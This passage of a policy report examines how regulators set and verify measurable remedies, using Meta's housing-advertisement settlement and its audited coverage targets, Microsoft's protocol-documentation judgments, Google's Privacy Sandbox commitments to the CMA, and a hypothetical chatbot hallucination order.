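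Such a test could show that the newer model hallucinated less, but not that the promise was the reason. The leading models on Artificial Analysis's reliability index improved greatly in about a year, so DeepSeek's models might well have improved without any commitments. To isolate the promise's effect, the laboratory would need to know what DeepSeek did differently because of the Italian case, which only DeepSeek can tell it.

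Testing downloaded models would also miss the live search, which runs on DeepSeek's own service. To measure any improvement there, someone would need answers collected from the Italian site before December 2025.

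## Meta's numerical targets for housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case with the US Justice Department about who sees housing advertisements. The settlement led to a formula, a set of numerical targets, three deadlines and an outside reviewer. Meta's duty was therefore much more exact than DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations, which included no baseline, target or second measurement.

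The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the lawsuit as the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under that law.

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in and around Cleveland, but the budget is rarely enough to reach everyone in it. Meta's software selects who sees the advertisement by predicting who will find it relevant. The Justice Department alleged that these predictions used users' sex and race. The people who saw a housing advertisement could therefore differ by sex and race from the people eligible to see it, regardless of what the landlord intended.

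### Agreeing on a number

A federal judge entered the settlement as a final judgment on 27 June 2022, making it a consent decree. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding of liability, and Meta denied any wrongdoing. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to withdraw a tool that helped housing advertisers find users similar to their existing customers, and to build a "Variance Reduction System" to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it.

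When the two sides signed the settlement, they had not agreed on how much the gap should narrow, and they gave themselves until 16 December 2022 to set a figure. Until then, Meta had to meet the Justice Department every month and explain what it had built and tested and how well the system was working. If the talks failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year. The department quoted Damian Williams, the US attorney in the case, as saying his office would then "proceed with the litigation". After a short extension, the two sides gave the judge their agreed targets on 9 January 2023.

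The department therefore received almost six months of test results before it committed to a number, and Meta had a good reason to agree because it otherwise faced a lawsuit. The procedure's weakness is that Meta ran the tests, so it strongly influenced what looked achievable.

The first targets do not seem to have been demanding. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's reports, published results for the period to the end of April 2023. For advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, Meta beat all four April targets, and three of its four results already met the August targets.

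### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

The settlement's measure is based on impressions, each of which is one showing of an advertisement to one user. The eligible audience is all users who fit the advertiser's choices and have seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days.

The eligible ratio for a group, such as men, is the group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, from every advertiser. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the particular housing advertisement. Variance measures the distance between the two (the word has a different meaning in statistics):

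Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios for a flat's advertisement are 50% men and 50% women, but Meta shows 40% of the impressions to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved reduces the gap for both groups.

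For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

The eligible ratio depends on both how many people there are and how many advertisements they see. If 500 men and 500 women fit the landlord's choices, but the men have seen twice as many advertisements as the women, the eligible ratio for men is about 67%. An advertisement that went two-thirds to men would then have a variance of zero. This is partly reasonable, because Meta can show an advertisement only to people who are using its platforms, but it also makes any imbalance in who normally sees advertisements part of the standard.

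### The coverage targets

Coverage is the share of housing advertisements in a four-month period that have a variance at or below a limit. The settlement uses two limits, 10% and 5%. If there were 10,000 advertisements and the coverage target at the 10% limit were 90.2%, at least 9,020 of them would need a variance of 10% or less.

The Justice Department's letter to the judge (2023) sets targets that rise in three steps during 2023 and then stay the same until the settlement ends. The last column below gives the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), dated 30 October.

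| Advertisements counted | Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
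| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These targets are duties of result, so Meta could design the system as it liked as long as it reached the figures. They also have the precision that the LabMD order lacked.

The targets allow about one in five advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race, with no restriction on how far they exceed it. Advertisements with variances of 11% and 60% both count as failures.

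Meta had to report its coverage every four months. It also had to report how often it mistook other advertisements for housing advertisements or failed to identify housing advertisements, because the system can correct only those that Meta recognises as such. If Meta missed a coverage target, it had to explain the likely cause and its plan for the next period. If it missed two in a row, the settlement allowed the parties to start a dispute procedure that could end in court.

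The letter does not state how many housing advertisements would have met the limits before Meta switched the system on, so the targets alone cannot show how much the system achieved. The results do show progress after that point. For race at the 5% limit, coverage of the larger advertisements rose from 56.7% in the first period to 63.4% at the end of 2023 and 68.8% by August 2024, and it kept rising after the targets had stopped rising. These figures may not be fully comparable, because Meta changed its counting rule in 2024. In 2023 it counted only advertisements that both started and finished within the four-month period, and afterwards it counted all those that finished within it.

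### What Guidehouse could inspect

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the department's consent, and paid its fees. For each housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions, Meta sent Guidehouse a coded identifier, the dates, each group's impressions in the eligible audience and for the advertisement itself, and Meta's own variance figure. Guidehouse then recalculated variance and coverage. In October 2024, its results matched Meta's to one decimal place on all eight measures.

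That agreement confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts that went into it. Guidehouse had no data on individual users because the settlement limited the use of sex and race data to totals to protect privacy. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented 10 million users with surnames and postal areas, along with 10,000 housing advertisements. Meta ran them through its own procedures, Guidehouse did the same work separately, and the two compared results. Such a test can reveal a badly designed procedure but cannot show that Meta's real records are complete.

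Guidehouse attached six observations to its October 2024 report. Four came from the invented data:

- Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience gave results consistent with random sampling.
- Variance and coverage for a sample can differ from the figures for the whole audience. Meta normally sampled 6,000 users, which Guidehouse considered enough.
- Meta adds random noise to its race estimates so that nobody can identify individuals, and the noise can change variance and coverage. It could raise coverage if many advertisements had very few impressions.
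- The results depend on how confident Meta must be before it assigns a user to a racial group. Meta used a threshold of 50%, which Guidehouse found reasonable.

The other two came from Meta's real data. Some samples were smaller than Meta had requested, and the calculation excluded some impressions because Meta did not know the user's sex or postal area, or because the area or audience was too small. Guidehouse tested the worst case by treating the seriously affected advertisements as failures. Among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

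The reviews repeated Meta's calculations and also brought two errors to light. In March 2024, Guidehouse reported that questions about the invented data had led Meta to discover a fault in its sampling software. In late 2023, only about 73% of samples contained all the users that Meta had requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing advertisements that also belonged to another category, such as credit. Meta still passed with these included, but its margin was small. Before the correction, its race coverage was 81.4%, against a target of 80.1%. With margins that small, a measurement error could easily determine whether a company passes.

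### An independent test with paired advertisements

Researchers from Princeton and the University of Southern California tested the system without Meta's help (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). They bought the same advertisement twice and declared only one copy to be a housing advertisement, which switched the system on for that copy.

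The researchers could not use real housing advertisements, because Meta's rules require advertisers to declare those. They used six others, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected Meta to show the hair product mostly to Black women and golf mostly to white men. They tested each advertisement for sex and for race on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

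The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The results for sex are less informative, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The race result has a technical weakness because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements that had the system switched on, and those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But without a working system, the hair product and golf advertisements should have drifted in opposite directions, and would have been unlikely to both stay within ten percentage points of the same figure in every trial. The test is therefore good evidence that the system changed what Meta's software did, which a report of coverage figures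 alone could not establish.

On average, advertisements with the system switched on reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. A landlord whose $20 would otherwise have reached 1,000 people would now reach about 902.

The cause is probably the way the system adjusts bids. Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Each advertisement's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus an allowance for quality. The system raises or lowers the bid, depending on which change it predicts would reduce the variance. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race, only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement. If it bids more for users whom the ordinary software would have passed over, the same budget buys fewer showings.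 Advertisers do not see these changes or what they cost.

### Where Meta extended the system voluntarily

The settlement covered only housing. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to US employment and credit advertisements later that year, though it had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for those advertisements.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair product advertisement. Without the system, 60–65% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a housing advertisement, the share fell to 43–44%, close to their estimated eligible ratio of 42%. The share was still 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and the variance stayed above 10%.

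The company, the advertisement and, by Meta's account, the technical framework were the same in each category, but only housing had a binding target, which suggests that the target made a difference. But the evidence covers only one advertisement and three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for adjusting the system differently in each category. Meta has not published targets for employment or credit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker results met its own standard.

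### Impressions instead of people

Meta could meet every target and still barely increase people's access to housing advertisements. One reason is that variance is based on impressions rather than reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an advertisement for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women have received equal numbers of impressions, so with an eligible ratio of 50:50 the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have learned about the flat.

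Meta is unlikely to go to that extreme, and Imana and colleagues do not show that it tried to meet the targets by repeating advertisements to the same people. But a milder version could happen without intent to cheat. If women in a given area are expensive to reach, the cheapest way to correct the balance may be to show the advertisement again to women who have already seen it. The settlement could have prevented this by applying the same formula to the number of people reached in each group.

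### Freedom to leave out large campaigns

Every advertisement with enough impressions counts equally towards coverage, so one with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet the overall target even if its largest campaigns failed.

To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled almost 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public records, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. A few very large campaigns accounted for most of the impressions. The 81% target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the limit. If these were the largest 19%, they would contain about 1.03 billion impressions, or 78.9% of the total, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. At the 5% limit, the target is 61%, and the largest 39% of advertisements would contain 90.3% of the impressions.

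The calculation shows what the targets permit, not what Meta did. It also assumes that spending on housing advertisements is as uneven as spending on political ones. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) warns that Meta could run the new system only on small campaigns and keep its old one for the rest. That would contradict the Justice Department's statement that the system would operate on all housing advertisements. Even if Meta ran it on all of them, it could put less effort into making it work for the largest campaigns, and the coverage figures would not reveal this.

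Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large advertisements. They also suggest that the reviewer compare the sizes of the advertisements that pass and fail. Guidehouse could probably have made this comparison with the data it already had, since Meta sent it the number of impressions for every advertisement.

### Levelling down

Levelling down makes two groups more equal by giving the better-served group less and the other group no more. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement 600 times to men and 400 times to women, with an eligible ratio of 50:50. The variance is 10%. If Meta then cuts the men's impressions to 400 and leaves the women's unchanged, the variance falls to zero.

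The hair product advertisement provides some evidence that this happens. In four of the six pairs that Imana and colleagues compared, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. Six pairs are too few to estimate reliably how common the problem is among housing advertisements.

A government lawyer could reasonably reply that levelling down is an acceptable way to end discrimination, because the Fair Housing Act forbids unequal treatment and does not entitle anyone to see more advertisements. But this reading makes the remedy less valuable to the people whom the discrimination harmed, since a woman who didn't see the advertisement before is no better off when fewer men see it.

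A settlement could guard against levelling down by also requiring that the total number of people reached not fall. This seems technically possible. Imana and colleagues tested another method, which splits an advertiser's budget, and found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Their result does not prove that the method would work across millions of advertisements, but it suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and that fairness does not require it.

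The measure also leaves out most of the characteristics that the Act protects. Ebadolahi points out that it covers sex and race but not disability or national origin, and that it does not cover combinations such as Black women. An advertisement could go almost entirely to Black men and white women and still have balanced totals for both sex and race.

### The end of public reporting

The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024, which Guidehouse updated that December. The department last changed the page on 21 January 2025. Federal prosecutors in New York last changed their separate page on Meta's compliance, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, on 24 January. Both pages still showed those dates about a year later, although reports on three more periods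 should have been ready by then.

The published results therefore stop at August 2024, about halfway through the period the targets covered. Reporting and review may have continued in private, because the settlement required Meta to send its reports to the department and the reviewer but not to publish them. The updates stopped within days of a change of administration in Washington, but the department has given no reason on either page. A clause requiring publication would have kept the results public regardless of the department's priorities.

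The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, a date fixed in advance regardless of Meta's results. The judge could enforce the settlement only during its term, so Meta no longer has a court-ordered duty to meet the coverage targets. If the department believed the old disparities had returned, it would probably have to bring a new case.

Some related rules have outlasted the settlement or remained in force until shortly before it ended. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for software developers updated in May 2026, still barred housing advertisers from choosing users by sex or postal code. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded only two altered sentences in Meta's help page on these categories between 28 June and 1 August. These rules cover only advertisers' choices, so they do not show whether Meta still corrects its software's choices about who sees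 a housing advertisement.

An outsider could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test. The 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising, and the method needs no data from Meta. If declaring an advertisement as housing no longer changes who sees it, Meta has probably weakened the system or switched it off.

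## Deadlines, extensions and abandoned plans

Meta's settlement ended on schedule, but two other long cases did not. The American judgments against Microsoft were due to expire in November 2007 but ran until May 2011, because Microsoft had not finished the work they required. Google's commitments to the CMA were due to last until February 2028, but the CMA ended them in October 2025 because Google had dropped the plan they governed.

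### What Microsoft had to write

In 2001 an American appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Two almost identical judgments followed in November 2002. The Justice Department and some states had negotiated one with Microsoft, and the judge wrote the other for states that had held out for stricter terms. Most of the terms restricted how Microsoft could treat its rivals and computer manufacturers, but Section III.E required Microsoft to share the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

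A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange messages, for example when an office worker's computer contacts a server to log in, open a shared file or print a page. A company that wanted to sell rival server software needed the rules written down in enough detail for its engineers to build a product that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. The judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, hoped that programs running on rival servers would eventually weaken the Windows monopoly.

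Microsoft found it difficult to write the rules down because the technology already existed, and some of the engineers who had built it had moved to other work or left the company. By 2009 the documents ran to nearly 30,000 pages.

Some critics thought the duty was a mistake from the start. Page and Childers (2009) objected in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* that it had almost nothing to do with what Microsoft had done wrong. Page (2009) writes in *Section 2 Symposium* that the Justice Department's own report on monopoly cases cited the duty as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy.

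### How the schedule worked

The agreed judgment created a Technical Committee of software experts. Microsoft paid them, but they worked for the Justice Department and the states that had sued it. They could read the Windows source code, which was far more access than Guidehouse had to Meta's data.

The committee's engineers tried to build working software from Microsoft's documents. When they found a gap or an error, they logged a "technical documentation issue" and gave it a priority, which determined how quickly Microsoft had to reply. Microsoft then proposed a correction, and the engineers judged whether it solved the problem.

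The judge followed all this through regular reports. Under a May 2003 order, the parties filed a full report about every six months and shorter ones in between. The plaintiffs and Microsoft each wrote their own part, and neither had to accept the other's account. By 2006 Microsoft was also filing monthly updates. The judge then questioned both sides at a public hearing.

Microsoft's main penalty for missing a deadline was having to explain the failure to a judge who could extend the judgments. The European Commission, by contrast, later fined Microsoft for breaking a separate promise to offer users a choice of browsers.

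### The failures of early 2006

In February 2006, more than three years into the judgments, the plaintiffs replaced the original deadlines with a simpler rule because they believed Microsoft could not turn the committee's findings into better documents quickly enough. Microsoft had 60 days to resolve any issue that blocked the committee's own work and that the committee could not easily solve itself. For everything else, it only had to use its best efforts. The committee placed 71 issues under the 60-day rule.

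The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (May 2006) records that Microsoft initially proposed corrections for 58 of the 71 issues, and that only five of them fully worked. Microsoft then assigned more senior engineers and checked its answers more carefully. About 35% of the next 17 corrections worked, and about 66% of the latest 37. Even so, 57 open issues were past the 60-day deadline on 8 May.

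The figures for the other issues were misleading. Between 8 February and 16 March, the total number of outstanding issues fell from 617 to 398, mainly because Microsoft closed 287 issues that were not subject to the 60-day rule. But when the committee checked a sample of Microsoft's replies on such issues from early 2006, slightly less than a third had fully resolved the problem. If that sample was typical, more than 190 of the 287 were not fully resolved. An agency that looked only at the total would have seen it fall by about 35% in five weeks and might have concluded that the remedy was working.

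### The reset

Microsoft asked one of its most senior executives, Robert Muglia, to find out what was going wrong. His team concluded that correcting the documents one issue at a time was unlikely to make them satisfactory in the foreseeable future, and that Microsoft would have to rewrite large parts of them.

The parties agreed to settle first a specification, a common template for what each document must contain, and then a timetable. Microsoft would then rewrite the documents, and the parties would test them. Microsoft had already begun a similar rewrite for the European Commission, using a specification agreed with the Commission's monitoring trustee. The American committee had reviewed two of the first three European documents and found them vastly better than the American ones.

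The 60-day rule had focused Microsoft's effort on individual faults when the documents needed a new structure. The rule was still useful because the record of rejected corrections made it hard to argue that a little more time would be enough.

### The price of more time

Because the rewrite could not be finished by November 2007, Microsoft agreed to extend Section III.E by two years. It also promised not to oppose the plaintiffs if they sought a further extension of up to three years, to November 2012. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove a breach to get more time. They said they were not accusing Microsoft of "willful and systematic violations", the judgment's term for the most serious kind of disobedience.

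Microsoft accepted two other conditions. From April 2006, companies that used the protocols would owe no royalties until the plaintiffs decided that the documents were "substantially complete". Muglia would also stay in charge of the rewrite, under a court order, until it was finished, and would answer the judge's questions at hearings. He was still doing so in January 2011.

The royalty condition was a sensible way to charge for delay, because Microsoft lost income for as long as the documents were inadequate and the companies that had to work with them got some relief. But the sum was probably small for Microsoft, since only 12 companies were then selling products that required royalties. Putting a named executive in charge may have mattered more. Microsoft had about 210 people working on the documents in May 2006, about 350 a year later and more than 600 by April 2009, although many of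 them also worked on the European version.

### Milestones for the rewrite

Microsoft divided the rewrite into five batches, or milestones, totalling about 157 documents. It would deliver the first in October 2006 and the last on 29 May 2007, with about 90 days after each delivery to produce a final version. Microsoft called the schedule "aggressive" and warned that it contained "virtually no buffer".

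In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (November 2006), the plaintiffs described what would count as evidence of success. The new documents should resolve a substantial majority of the old issues. The committee's engineers should also find new issues at a much lower rate than before, and less serious ones, when they used the documents to build software. Because the plaintiffs set these tests before seeing the results, neither side could easily choose a more flattering measure afterwards.

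Microsoft delivered the first batch on time, but in February 2007 it reported that it had left some protocols off the list. It had overlooked some, and others were new features of its next server product. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2007) shows that Microsoft added a sixth batch and moved the final delivery to 20 July. By June the list had grown to 201 documents.

A milestone can show only whether a company has delivered what is on the list, so the committee hired one consulting firm to review how Microsoft had searched for missing protocols and another to look for them in the Windows source code. The plaintiffs also increased the penalty for incomplete work. If they found that the added batch was not substantially complete, the royalty-free period would run for another 18 months after Microsoft corrected it, or another three years if the whole set fell short.

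### How the end moved to 2011

In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions in the states' judgments until November 2009. Some of the states had asked for the extension, and the Justice Department had opposed it. She cited "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation and reasoned that the provisions were meant to work together. Microsoft's delay in meeting one obligation therefore prolonged several others.

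In April 2009 the parties agreed to another extension, of 18 months, which moved the end date to 12 May 2011. Microsoft was then finishing a further set of documents explaining how the protocols worked together, with the last due in June 2009. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2009) explains why the plaintiffs chose 18 months. The committee needed that long to examine the documents that rival companies were most likely to use, and the plaintiffs preferred one definite date to a new debate every six or twelve months. They kept the right to ask for up to 18 months more.

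The same report describes two standards for the documents. They would be "substantially complete" once a first reading suggested that they covered the required information reasonably thoroughly and clearly. Microsoft could then start charging royalties again, even though the plaintiffs expected thousands of issues to remain. Before they let the judgments expire, the plaintiffs wanted reasonable certainty that the documents were complete, accurate and usable.

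Microsoft remained free to change Windows while the judgments were in force, and each new version brought more protocols to document and check. The parties agreed that a forthcoming version could not justify another extension, because Microsoft would always be working on one and the judgments might never end. The same problem would arise much more often under a remedy for an AI company that replaces its models every few months.

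### The plan to close the remaining issues

In 2010 the parties agreed on a timetable for the final year. It measured progress against the number of issues open on 30 April 2010. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2010) sets out the targets, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Status Conference* (2011) records the status on 19 January 2011.

| Date | Target, compared with 30 April 2010 | Position in January 2011 |
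|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2010 | Issues over 180 days old down to 25% | Missed: 40 left, against a target of 36 |
| 1 January 2011 | Issues over 90 days old down to 15%; committee stops logging new issues | Target met on 5 December |
| 15 March 2011 | All open issues down to 15%, and the two highest priorities also down to 15%; issues over 90 days old down to 5% | Parties expected to miss |
| 15 April 2011 | All open issues down to 5%, and the two highest priorities also down to 5% | Parties expected to meet it or come close |

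The separate targets for old issues were a good idea because issues that stay open for months tend to be the difficult ones, and a company can make its total look better by fixing only the easy ones. The early dates also helped the parties notice delays. In September 2010 they saw that work on the oldest issues was going slowly and changed their procedures before the October deadline. Microsoft still missed that deadline, but by only four issues.

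### Why the number of issues rose

The number of outstanding issues rose and fell for reasons that often had little to do with the quality of the documents.

| Date | Outstanding | Still being worked on | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2006 | 617 | | Original documents |
| 16 March 2006 | 398 | | Microsoft had closed many issues, often inadequately |
| 31 October 2006 | 943 | | Microsoft was rewriting the documents and closed no issues that month |
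| 31 May 2007 | 627 | | 445 in old documents, 182 in rewritten ones |
| 31 August 2010 | 1,941 | 1,203 | Final review under way |
| 30 September 2010 | 2,390 | 1,082 | Final review under way |
| 31 December 2010 | 7,071 | 6,243 | Committee's last month of logging new issues |
| 18 January 2011 | | 3,632 | Committee and Microsoft both closing issues |

In September 2010 the number of outstanding issues rose by 449, while the number still being worked on fell by 121. The two could move in opposite directions because an issue stayed on the outstanding list until Microsoft had published the corrected document and the committee had checked it. More than half of the 2,390 issues on the list already had an agreed solution.

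The increase in December was much larger. The committee logged 5,469 issues that month, up from an average of 619 a month from September to November. At the January hearing, Kollar-Kotelly said the natural assumption was "that there's potentially a problem" and asked why the plaintiffs were not worried.

Adam Severt, for the Justice Department, answered that the number of issues per page had stayed about the same, but the committee had read far more pages than anyone expected. Like Microsoft, the committee was under deadline pressure. It was due to stop looking for new issues on 1 January, so its engineers worked overtime in December to finish their planned review. They also stopped helping Microsoft with old issues so they could look for new ones.

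Suppose the documents contain two issues in every 10 pages. Engineers who read 3,000 pages in one month will log 600 issues, and if they read 27,000 pages the next month they will log 5,400, even though the documents have not become worse. An agency should therefore ask for the number of issues per page as well as the total, just as it should ask for the rate of a chatbot's errors as well as their number.

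Severt's answer was a good reply to the fear that the documents were getting worse. It was weaker evidence that they were getting better, because a steady rate means the newly read pages had about as many faults as the earlier ones. The lawyers also did not give the judge the figures per page.

Kollar-Kotelly also asked what would be left after the judgments ended. The number of known issues was almost certain to fall once the committee stopped looking for new ones. Microsoft had closed about 2,500 in the first 18 days of January, and could clear the remaining known issues by 1 May by closing about 260 a week. Severt accepted that some undiscovered issues would remain, but argued that they would matter less because the committee had examined the most important documents first. Stephen Houck, for California's group of states, remarked that the parties had finally learned to do the work well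 and efficiently just as they were about to end it.

### Whether the standard was too high

Page and Childers propose an easier test, based on how well Microsoft responded to the needs of real developers. They argue that the court came close to demanding perfection, since Microsoft had to produce documents in which the plaintiffs' engineers could find no problems. No software company holds its own products to that standard.

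Some of the evidence supports them. Muglia told the judge in 2011 that people had downloaded the documents more than 550,000 times, but people outside Microsoft and the committee reported only about 15 issues a month. The committee had found more than 300 times as many in December.

Outsiders may have reported few problems because few of them were building anything. In 2007 only 13 of the 29 companies with royalty-bearing licences were selling products that used the protocols. Three others told California's lawyers that they had signed up only for research or review, and another three told them that they saw too little business need to develop a product. A standard based on user complaints works badly when the product's poor quality has discouraged people from using it. Download figures are not a reliable substitute either. Microsoft reported 380,000 downloads in April 2009 and later corrected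 the figure to 274,000 because its system had counted some downloads twice.

*Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (Page and Childers, 2007) made the deeper criticism that, despite enormous effort by both sides, the duty had not achieved its goal of opening the market for PC operating systems to greater competition. The paper appeared four years before the judgments ended, but the later reports mainly measure pages, issues and downloads. They show that the schedule eventually produced much better documents, not that those documents weakened the Windows monopoly.

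### Google's schedule worked as a brake

Microsoft's deadlines pushed it to finish something. The schedule in Google's commitments was there to stop Google from moving too soon.

Google's Privacy Sandbox aimed to protect Chrome users' privacy by replacing third-party cookies with new tools for advertisers. One of these, Topics, sorted the websites a person visited into broad subjects that advertisers could use. Another, Protected Audience, ran advertising auctions on the user's device.

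The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) required Google to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies. During this standstill the CMA could reopen its investigation and, if necessary, order temporary measures to protect competition. The commitments also listed what Google had to consider when designing the tools, including privacy, competition, publishers' income and users' control over their data. They set no deadline for finishing any of the tools.

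Google reported to the CMA every quarter on its progress, its timetable and its responses to other companies' comments. The CMA published these reports, usually alongside a report of its own. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, ING Bank served as monitoring trustee, with help from a technical consultancy. ING checked whether Google misused data, favoured its own advertising business or evaded the rules against either, but it did not have to judge whether the new tools worked.

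The CMA published guidance in 2022 and 2023 so that advertising firms and publishers would run comparable experiments on Google's new tools, using test settings that Google had built into Chrome. The results, which the CMA summarised in June 2025, suggested that publishers would earn materially less with the tools as they then stood than with cookies. Google replied that small tests could not show how the tools would perform once the whole market used them. The objection is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any test of a new advertising system before launch. The experiments still gave the CMA evidence that did not come from Google.

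### How Google's plan ended

In July 2024 Google announced that it would keep third-party cookies and ask Chrome users whether to allow them. The CMA decided that its concerns remained and that the commitments needed updating. They were still discussing changes in February 2025. When Google dropped the new prompt as well in April, the commitments still covered the plan it had abandoned nine months earlier.

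Google continued to publish reports. In its *Privacy Sandbox Progress Report* (2025), which covers April to June, the timetable lists "No changes" for each month. Google answered many comments about its tools by repeating that it would take the feedback into account while it considered the tools' future. The duty to report had lost most of its purpose, but the report still contained some useful information, including that companies were abandoning Protected Audience because of its cost and weak demand from advertisers.

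The CMA consulted on Google's request for release, and all fifteen respondents objected. One trade association called the CMA's reasoning circular. The CMA thought the new tools were too unimportant to distort competition, but the association argued that they were unimportant only because the commitments had restrained Google. The CMA replied that the tools mattered little because the cookies were staying and worked better, which is convincing as long as the cookies stay.

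Google told the CMA in May 2025 that it would not significantly reduce the tracking information available in Chrome's standard mode, but it reserved the right to respond to particular privacy, security and legal problems. On 10 October it told the CMA that it was retiring several of the tools, including Topics and Protected Audience. It announced this publicly on 17 October, the day the CMA released Google from its commitments. The consultation had closed in July, so respondents had commented without knowing that these tools would be retired.

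The CMA could investigate again if Google revived the plan, but the standstill would no longer apply. The original case took 13 months from the start of the investigation to binding commitments. One compromise would have been to end the quarterly reports and the trustee's work but keep the duty to give 60 days' notice until February 2028. The CMA's point about the burden of monitoring is persuasive for the reports but less so for a notice duty, which would have placed almost no burden on Google unless it revived the plan. But the CMA could not have imposed this compromise alone, because British law only lets it accept a variation that the company offers.

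### Competition protected, privacy tools abandoned

The commitments were meant to protect competition while Google replaced the cookies. Rival advertising firms could still use the cookies when the commitments ended, so the harm the CMA feared did not occur. It is uncertain how much the commitments contributed to this outcome. They gave other companies information and a say in the design, but Google never removed the cookies, so the standstill was never tested. Google attributed its change of plan to new privacy technology, AI-based safeguards and changing regulation around the world.

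The privacy project largely failed to meet its own aims. After six years of work, third-party cookies remained in Chrome's standard mode and Google was retiring the main tools meant to replace them. Google did not breach its commitments, because it had never promised the CMA that it would finish the tools or remove the cookies. It had to consider privacy, among other things, when designing the tools.

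Releasing Google from its commitments early made sense because its plan was the source of the CMA's concern. When an AI company promises to fix a fault, abandoning the plan leaves the fault in place. If Hearth announced in May that it would not retrain its chatbot after all, the chatbot would still invent cases in 8 of every 100 answers, and the agency would have no reason to release Hearth from its commitments.

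Hearth's order could allow an early exit only if Hearth met the 3% limit in two consecutive reports or withdrew the chatbot. After withdrawing it, Hearth would still have to give the agency 60 days' notice before launching a similar product. If Hearth was making progress but needed more time, the agency could extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, and Hearth's customers would pay nothing until the chatbot met the limit.

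## Who checks the report

Two good reports in a row would release Hearth from its order early. Hearth writes those reports, so the agency needs someone to check them.

Suppose Hearth reports that 56 of 2,000 answers cited an invented case, a rate of 2.8%. A checker would start by repeating the arithmetic, but that would not reveal any answers Hearth had wrongly counted as clean. If Hearth had overlooked 20 such answers, the true rate would be 3.8%, above the 3% limit. The checker would therefore read a sample of the answers counted as clean and look up the cases they cite. It would also find out whether Hearth had tested the version its customers use, and it might put the same 2,000 questions to the live chatbot. Finally, it would tell the agency what it had found and what it could not check.

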